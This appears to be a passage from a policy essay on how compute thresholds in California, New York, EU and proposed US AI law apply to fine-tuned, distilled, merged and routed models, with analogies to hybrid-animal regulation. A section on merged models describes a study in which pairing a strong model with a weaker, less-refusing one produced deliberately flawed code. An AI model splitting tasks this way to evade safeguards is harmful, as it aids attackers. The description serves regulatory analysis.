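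But the reader's interpretation fits the words "the person has used" poorly, because Dunmore did not use Marlow's computers. It would also count a student who downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it for an afternoon as a frontier developer. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

The counting rule is also unclear because it includes modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier model, without saying which developer. If that means only Marlow, Dunmore's operations don't count, so the model stays at 9.9 × 10^25 and nobody would owe duties in that case either.

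New York's amended law uses almost the same words. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and might use them to clarify whether it covers these companies. California gave its agencies no similar power, and the California Department of Technology can only recommend better definitions in its yearly review.

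*More on SB 53* also raises the question of what happens to the original developer if a stranger modifies its model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the original developer might not know about a stranger's modification, let alone be able to describe it.

This seems less of a danger than the essay suggests. The report is due before or when a developer deploys the modified version. Deploying means making the model available to others, and it was the stranger who did that, not Marlow. The essay proposed a sentence to rule out the other reading, but the legislature didn't add one. It is less clear how the duty to report incidents applies. A frontier developer must report serious incidents involving "its frontier models", and a court might have to decide whether a stranger's altered copy is still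 one of them.

### One third of the original

The European Commission treats a changed model differently depending on who changed it. If a developer trains its own model further, or pays someone else to do so, the Commission considers the result the same model and adds the extra compute to the model's total. An unconnected company that changes a model takes on duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

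A third of Marlow's 9.9 × 10^25 is 3.3 × 10^25, and Dunmore falls far short of that. Marlow's model is well above the EU's own threshold of 10^25, so Marlow has the heavier duties for the original. But neither company has to assess what Dunmore did unless the Commission decides that the change was significant anyway.

The Commission uses a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more operations in a larger model. A fixed amount would cover trivial changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's website, it is harder to say who made the change. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would usually point to the developer.

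A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute went into it. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its general thresholds:

| Original model | Modification that creates duties |
|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | More than about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

This fallback is strict. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10^25 operations to change it before taking on duties, while a company that doesn't know takes them on at a sixth of that amount. If the original took 9 × 10^24, the fallback is about 90 times lower than a third of the original's compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore shifts work onto its customers, which gives them a reason to choose a rival that publishes the figure.

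A modifier's duties depend on the original model. If that was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document only its own changes and data. If it was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the new one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the heavier duties. The Commission defends this by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risks.

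The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But much smaller changes can matter. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took the model from failing most of the competition's problems to solving most of them, with less than 4% of the effort spent on pre-training. An outside company that did the same work would have been far below the threshold.

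The EU also has a version of the Dunmore gap. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidance on reused weights, the new model's total includes the original training, so it comes to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company would normally have no duties.

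### Three companies, one after another

Suppose a model is trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 1.0 × 10^25. Three unconnected companies then modify it in turn, each adding 0.9 × 10^25 operations.

| Company | Its own addition, as a share of the original | All additions so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 60% |
| Third | 30% | 90% |

None of the three additions passes the one-third threshold. If one company had made all three, its 2.7 × 10^25 operations would have been far above it. Comparing each addition with the version just before it makes it even easier to stay below the threshold, because the compute behind that version grows with each step. The shares are then 30%, 23% and 19%.

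This is a modern case of the sorites paradox, which tradition credits to Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. *Soros* is Greek for a heap, and the argument goes like this:

1. A million grains of sand make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, one grain fewer still makes a heap.
3. Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

Both starting claims seem true, and repeating the second one 999,999 times leads to an absurd conclusion. Philosophers still disagree about what goes wrong. Timothy Williamson argues that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number, though nobody can know what it is. Others think that "this is a heap" can be partly true, and that it becomes slightly less true with each step.

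A legislature doesn't have to wait for them to agree. It can declare that a heap starts at 10,000 grains, which makes the second claim false at exactly one point. A threshold for total compute works the same way. The one-third rule, applied separately to each company, brings the second claim back, because it treats a model as unchanged after any modification below a third. Companies can therefore change a model greatly through a series of smaller modifications, and the rule will still treat it as unchanged.

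The Commission could solve this by measuring from a fixed starting point, adding up all the changes since a company last took responsibility for the model. The second company would then bring the total to 1.8 × 10^25, cross the threshold and take on the duties, and later changes would be measured against its version. That company might complain that it had added no more than the first. It could anticipate the duties if each company had to pass on a record of what it had added, but people who share altered models anonymously would rarely keep one.

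The ship of Theseus is a different puzzle. Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they rotted, and that philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if someone kept the old planks and put them back together. There would then be two ships, one with an unbroken history and the other with the original wood.

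The heap puzzle is about when a description stops being true, and the ship puzzle is about which later object is the earlier one. The second question is awkward for AI models. Fine-tuning can adjust every parameter while barely changing the model's behaviour, and distillation can preserve much of the behaviour in entirely new parameters. While a developer keeps updating its own model, thousands of people may also be altering copies of the version it published last year.

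Officials can avoid much of this by deciding what they need to know about a model. For years, Britain's vehicle licensing agency used points to decide whether a rebuilt car could keep its registration number. A car needed eight points. It got five for the original chassis, two each for the original suspension, axles, transmission and steering, and only one for the original engine. If the agency had cared about speed, it would have given the engine far more. A model's ancestry matters to an official deciding whose training records to inspect, but it is a poor guide to whether last year's risk assessment still holds, which depends on what the model can do now.

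### Earlier clauses on fine-tuning and distillation

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount of compute instead of a fraction. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, its final version covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $34 million, so the cost condition would have mattered only if the price had fallen below about 60 cents per chip-hour. The compute threshold is 30% of the training compute of a parent model trained with 10^26 operations, which is close to the EU's fraction, but only 3% for a parent trained with 10^27.

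Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for copies of its model that others had altered in smaller ways. The bill defined alterations broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. This would have closed the gap that Dunmore illustrates, at least for models descended from a covered one. But a company that published its model's weights would have had to answer for strangers' changes that it could neither see nor stop, and supporters of open models objected strongly.

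New York tried to cover distillation directly. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already spending heavily. It counted only the cost of the final training run, and $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations at $2 per chip-hour. On the assumptions used above, DeepSeek's training of the 32-billion-parameter student would have cost less than $2,000. The clause also excluded models distilled from a distilled model, because the teacher had to exceed the main compute and cost thresholds itself. And the act's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in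 total on training frontier models, so a start-up whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled one had no duties under the act.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the clause, as Cooley notes. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces it with California's counting rule, under which a teacher model's training doesn't count towards its student because the student isn't a modified version of the teacher. The clause covered little, so a less noticed deletion may matter more. The original act made large developers test whether others could modify a frontier model, or use it to create another, in a way that increased the risk. This gave the task to the company that could still restrict access to the model. The new list of required topics doesn't include an equivalent test.

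The European Commission also leaves out the teacher's own training, but it counts the operations the teacher uses to write private training data for a model that might pose systemic risk. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

That alone is 80% of the EU threshold. If the same text is publicly available, the Commission counts none of it, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other text on the internet. Two identical student models could therefore have very different compute totals.

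### Changes that call for a new risk assessment

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, if the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature.

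This definition has an advantage over counting operations. Publishing a model's weights takes no training but lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the bill would require a new report before publication. However, the definition is nearly circular, because a change is substantial if it calls for a new assessment, and the bill doesn't specify when one is called for. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write those criteria. California leaves the equivalent decision largely to companies, since large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

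The definition also fits some changes badly. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking, but deploys it almost exactly as before, to the same customers through the same website. The company would probably still have to report, because officials would treat the result as a new model or the skill as a new feature, but it could argue otherwise.

The bill uses the same term when it lists what counts towards 10^26 operations. The term makes little sense there because releasing weights uses no training compute, unlike fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The drafters seem to have copied California's sentence and replaced "material modifications" with a term they had defined for another purpose.

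Dunmore might be more likely to count as a frontier developer under this bill than under California's law, because the bill's definition omits California's words "the person has used". The bill covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which could describe Dunmore if the quantity includes Marlow's run. Congress has time to clarify the definition. Saxena reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

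### Judging a model by its parent

A law could instead ask how closely a new model resembles a covered one. Here are invented results for a covered parent and two models that people made from it:

| | Parent | Distilled copy | Copy without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| General knowledge | 90 | 61 | 90 |
| Dangerous requests refused | 98% | 40% | 3% |
| Contains the parent's weights | Yes | No | Yes |

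The distilled copy is a good argument for judging a model by its similarity to another. It is nearly as good at hacking as its parent model, yet a compute threshold could easily miss it, and California only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The gap in general knowledge might mislead an official who compared the two models overall, so the law would have to name the abilities that matter, as would any rule about "substantially similar" models.

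Once the law tests a model's capabilities directly, the model's descent from a parent matters less. A model that scores 76 on the hacking test is equally dangerous whether it learned from the parent or from scratch, and a law that covered only the first case would be hard to defend. Requiring proof of descent would also give companies a reason to hide where their training data came from. Without that requirement, the law would test only capability, using the parent's score as the benchmark.

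The parent model is still useful as evidence. If officials know that a model learned from a covered one, they have good reason to test it early and already know which dangers to look for. The law could go further and presume that the new model is covered until its developer shows that it lacks the parent's dangerous abilities.

Judging a model by its likeness to its parent works less well for the copy without safeguards. It correctly leads officials to cover the copy, which can do everything its parent can. But it also implies that the parent's risk assessment still applies, and that assessment may have relied on the parent refusing 98% of dangerous requests. A regulator therefore needs to check whether the new model has the dangerous abilities and, separately, whether anything the parent's assessment relied on has changed.

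Even a good test may not reach the person responsible, because someone who strips a model's safeguards in half an hour and posts it under a false name won't write a report. The developer of the parent model is much easier to find and can test a version without safeguards before publishing the weights. A law that required this testing would address the most predictable modification in advance, without anyone having to decide whether the altered copy was a new model.

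Less predictable changes would still need a rule, but it would have to put little burden on the people who make them. Alibaba has counted more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family alone. Most of them probably involve only minor changes, such as answering in another language or a different tone, but a rule that presumed every descendant of a covered model to be covered would require paperwork for each.

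## Merged models and systems built from several parts

Developers can make a model by combining several existing ones. In 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, combined a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics, using software that tried many ways of mixing their parameters and kept the best. On a set of school mathematics problems in Japanese, the three original models scored about 10%, 18% and 30%. The combined model scored about 52%, although it was no larger than any of them.

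Other products are composite systems, made from several models or from a model joined to tools and other software. For example, a chatbot may pass each question to one of several models, or a group of AI agents may divide up a job. Most coverage thresholds are written for one model with one training history, so it is often unclear how they apply to composite systems.

### Four ways to combine models

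Weight merging means averaging the parameters of trained models or combining them in some other way. The models need the same design, and usually they also need to come from the same pre-training run, because models trained separately from scratch store the same skill in different places. "Model soups" (2022) averaged several fine-tuned versions of one image model, and the result beat the best single version by 0.7 percentage points. Gains tend to be small when the original models have all learned the same task, but they can be much larger when each has learned something the others haven't, as with Sakana's model.

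Developers can also combine expert models into one. In a method researchers at Meta described in 2024, a developer copies a base model, trains each copy on a different subject, and combines the copies into a single network. The developer keeps some layers from each copy as separate "experts", averages the rest, and trains the result briefly so that it learns which experts to use for each token.

A router is a program that sends each query to one of several separate models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. Routers mainly save money. The RouteLLM project (2024) sent hard questions to GPT-4 and easy ones to a cheaper model. This cut the cost of one chat test by more than 85% while keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance.

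A router can also perform better overall than any of the models it chooses between. Suppose three specialist models each score 90 in their own subject and 50 in the other two. Each averages about 63, but a router that always chooses the right specialist averages 90. If one of the subjects is hacking, the router does no better at it than the hacking specialist does alone, so a regulator worried about hacking could test the three models separately and miss little.

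A team of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 models as helpers, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90% on the company's own research test. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Later that year, Google researchers compared 180 arrangements of agents. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which the agents could divide up. On a planning task whose steps had to happen in order, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

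Safeguards may also fail when someone combines models. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt had a strong model do the difficult but harmless parts of a task and a weaker model, less likely to refuse, do the malicious parts. Together the models wrote code with a deliberate security flaw 43% of the time, while neither did so more than 3% of the time alone.

### How much compute went into a merged model?

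Suppose a company averages two models that each have 400 billion parameters and each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Averaging takes one addition and one halving for each parameter:

2 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^11 FLOP

An H100 chip at half speed could do that in about two thousandths of a second. The merged model's training compute could be counted as this tiny figure, the larger parent's 6 × 10^25, or the two parents' total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

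There is a fourth possibility, because models that merge well usually share a pre-training run. If both parents started from a base model that took 5.5 × 10^25 operations, and each then had 0.5 × 10^25 of further training, counting each run once gives

5.5 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The table also includes a router over three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 each. The router is a small model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens.

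| What the law counts | Merge, unrelated parents | Merge, shared base | Router over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the models' totals | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Every training run, once | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Largest model only | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Cost of combining only | 8 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^17 |

When models are merged, the European Commission's guidelines add the compute behind the combined weights to the new model's total, so two unrelated parents give 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The guidelines don't address parents that share a base model, but their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests counting each run once. Whether the base is counted once or twice could decide whether a smaller model is covered. If the base took 7 × 10^24 operations and each parent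 added 10^24, the total is 9 × 10^24 with the base counted once, which is below the EU threshold, and 1.6 × 10^25 with it counted twice, which is above it.

The outcome is less clear when an outside company merges two models that other people published. The one-third test for fine-tuning applies here too. The merge itself uses almost no compute, but if the second parent's training counts as part of the modification, the company easily passes the one-third mark. The Commission's rule on combined weights supports counting that training, but the guidelines don't give an example.

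The American texts don't mention merging. California's text counts "the original training run" and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, and the New York State Senate text uses the same words. Lawyers in both states can usually read a singular word as including the plural, so a court could add the two parents' training operations together. It could also decide that averaging parameters isn't training. A company that trained both parents would find that argument hard to make, because it did use 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A hobbyist who downloaded both used almost none and probably isn't a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would probably raise the same questions.

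Counting every run once seems the fairest of the four rules. Adding up the parents' totals would put a merge of 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of one model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations at 1.4 × 10^26, although nearly all of that is the same run counted 20 times. Counting only the largest parent would open a loophole, because a developer could train a base with 4 × 10^25 operations, give eight copies another 10^25 each, and assemble them into a single model. That model would be counted at 5 × 10^25 operations, although training it took 1.2 × 10^26.

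Even a fair count of training compute is a poor predictor of a merged model's abilities. Sakana's merged model was far better than its parent models, but merging two nearly identical models may produce one that is no better than either.

### Three models behind one router

Customers see the router and its three models as one product. The European Commission's rule on merging doesn't clearly apply to them, because a router leaves each model's weights separate and the guidelines don't mention routers. The natural reading is that they count as three models. In this example each model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 anyway, and putting a model into a larger system doesn't end its developer's duties. But three models of 4 × 10^24 would each fall below the threshold, even though training them took 1.2 × 10^25 in total.

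In its answers to developers' questions, the European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the AI Act's rules for models and for systems both apply to it. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. But the power to designate covers models, so if the danger came from three models working together, officials would have to designate one of them or argue that the three were really a single model.

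California's law is ambiguous about whether three models and a router count as one model. It defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the combination fits that description quite well. If it is one model, it took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and the law covers it. But the law also refers to harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software", which implies that the model is only one part of what a customer uses, so a court would probably count three models.

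Executive Order 14409 avoids the counting problem because its threshold depends on cyber capabilities. But the White House text applies the threshold to "an AI model" without defining the term, while a Congressional Research Service summary refers to "an AI system". The difference would matter for a team of agents.

A mixture of experts has a router inside it, and every law discussed here would treat it as one model and count all its training toward the threshold. But a developer that keeps the experts as separate models behind an external router may stay below the threshold, even if customers can't tell the two products apart.

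### Trout with mixed ancestry

Wildlife officials have faced similar questions for decades. The US Endangered Species Act protects listed species and subspecies of animals and plants, as well as distinct populations of vertebrates. It does not settle how to treat the offspring of a listed animal and an unlisted one. *Hybrid Species and the ESA*, a 2015 law article, argues that the act's definition of species and the best available science often give officials little help with hybrids.

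At first, opinions from the Interior Department's lawyers generally kept officials from using the act to conserve hybrids. The department withdrew those opinions in December 1990, because genetic studies had shown that animals of related species interbreed more often than biologists had thought, and requiring purity could have left whole species unprotected. Gray wolves in the eastern United States, for example, seemed to carry DNA from another species, though it didn't show in their appearance or behaviour.

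The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Proposed Policy on the Treatment of Intercrosses and Intercross Progeny* (1996) would have protected a hybrid that had the characteristic traits of its listed parent's species and resembled that species more than it resembled an animal halfway between its two parent species. Half-and-half crosses would not have qualified. Crosses bred in captivity generally would not have qualified either, unless they were part of an approved recovery plan. Officials could have considered an animal's measurements, behaviour, ecology and genes. If they couldn't yet tell a young hybrid from a protected animal, they would have protected it until they could.

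Erwin explains in *Hybridizing Law* that the agencies have never adopted an explicit policy on hybrids, despite calls for one since the early 1990s, and still decide cases one at a time.

For example, people had stocked the westslope cutthroat trout's rivers with rainbow trout for more than a century, and the two interbred. Conservation groups asked the government to list the cutthroat as threatened, but the Fish and Wildlife Service refused in 2000. It had counted hybrids as part of the population, even though it also called hybridisation a threat. In 2002 a court told it to explain the contradiction and reconsider.

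The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2003) gave appearance priority over genetics, because biologists had always classified trout mainly by features such as spots and scales. Genetic tests could detect foreign ancestry of less than 1%, which seemed too little to disqualify a fish that looked and lived like a cutthroat trout. Where officials had only genetic data, they would count a population as cutthroat if less than 20% of its genes came from other trout. They chose 20% because fish below that level most likely looked the same as pure ones.

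In *American Wildlands v. Kempthorne* (2008), the D.C. Circuit upheld this approach as reasoned and scientific. *D.C. Circuit*, a summary of the case by the advocacy group Pacific Legal Foundation, points out that the agency conceded it might count some fish that looked right but had more than 20% foreign ancestry.

Officials worried that outside genes would swamp the trout subspecies, but the Florida panther needed outside genes to survive. By the 1990s it was so inbred that in 1995 biologists released eight female Texas cougars to breed with it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service noted that the two animals had probably interbred naturally when their ranges were wider.

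### Wolf-dogs

States regulate crosses between wolves and dogs mainly to protect people, which makes these rules a closer comparison for AI. California requires a state permit to own a first-generation cross but not to own its offspring, although cities and counties can add their own rules. Pennsylvania's definition of exotic wildlife includes wolf crosses that resemble wolves in features or appearance. Florida regulates a cross as wildlife if its size, characteristics and behaviour make it indistinguishable from the wild animal. Michigan, which banned new wolf-dogs in 2000, provides for approved experts with at least ten years of training and field experience to identify them.

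Each test has weaknesses. Read literally, California's exemption for offspring would cover the pups of a first-generation cross and a wolf, which are three-quarters wolf. Owners misstate ancestry, and littermates of later generations can inherit quite different amounts of wolf DNA. A malamute can look more like a wolf than some wolf-dogs do. Behaviour is more directly related to the danger, but a calm puppy may become an aggressive adult.

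A test based on each law's purpose can give the same animal a different status under different laws. No rabies vaccine is licensed in the US for wolf-dogs, so health officials may treat a vaccinated pet wolf-dog that bites someone as an unvaccinated wild animal, even where its owner needs no permit.

### Applying the animal tests to AI

| Test | AI equivalent | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
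| Share of ancestry | Training compute, or the share of weights from a covered model | A small share may carry over much of a skill or none of it |
| Appearance | Design, brand or user interface | Three models behind a router look like one chatbot |
| Behaviour | Capability tests | Results depend on the tools and models in the test |
| Purpose of protection | The risk the law targets | Different risks may require different units |

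In the trout decision, officials preferred to judge the fish by appearance, and used ancestry when they had only genetic data. The 20% line was a proxy for appearance, much as training compute is a proxy for capability. The decision suggests that a regulator with good test results for a merged model should give them more weight than the compute used to train its parent models. Before anyone has built the merged model, the regulator may have only the compute figures to use.

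Officials can test an AI system's abilities directly and repeatedly. They can give copies of the same system a thousand hacking tasks, then try again with better tools, but nobody can run repeated tests of how a puppy will behave as an adult. AI regulators therefore have less need than Michigan's wolf-dog experts to rely on resemblance or intuition.

Trout take years to breed, so a finding about a population usually stays useful for some time, but developers can recombine AI systems in minutes. A company with ten models can form 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 different groups of them. If it can also switch three tools on or off, there are 8,184 possible systems, even with every model's parameters unchanged. No regulator could test them all, and a result for one might be out of date within hours.

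### Model, system or service?

Duties on security, publication of weights and early notice to officials only make sense for a model, so a law should keep the model as the unit for them. A model's weights are a file that a thief can steal or a developer can publish, and a rule about protecting them has to apply to that file whatever product uses it. The developer can also estimate the model's compute before training, which makes early notice possible.

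A law that uses capability as a criterion has to specify which system testers should examine, because even a plain model needs software to run it. Covering every possible system would be unworkable. A more practical unit is the deployed service, meaning what a company offers to customers together with what its own staff use, because one company chooses the models and tools in that service and can switch it off.

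In the router example, the company would test the whole product for dangerous abilities, with the strongest tools and the largest team of agents that it allows. It would test again before adding a model or tool, or before allowing a larger team. It couldn't avoid the duty by keeping its models separate, and it wouldn't need to test the other possible combinations. If it rented one of the models from another developer, that developer would still be responsible for that model and its weights.

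California's law already applies a similar test to harm. A catastrophe can count even if the frontier model was working with other software, provided the model materially contributed. But who the law covers depends mainly on the model's training.

Covering services leaves one gap, because users can combine models themselves. In the experiment with flawed code, the user combined two models from different developers, and no company offered that combination as a service. The developer of the stronger model could still test it before release alongside a weak model with few safeguards, since an attacker could easily combine the two.
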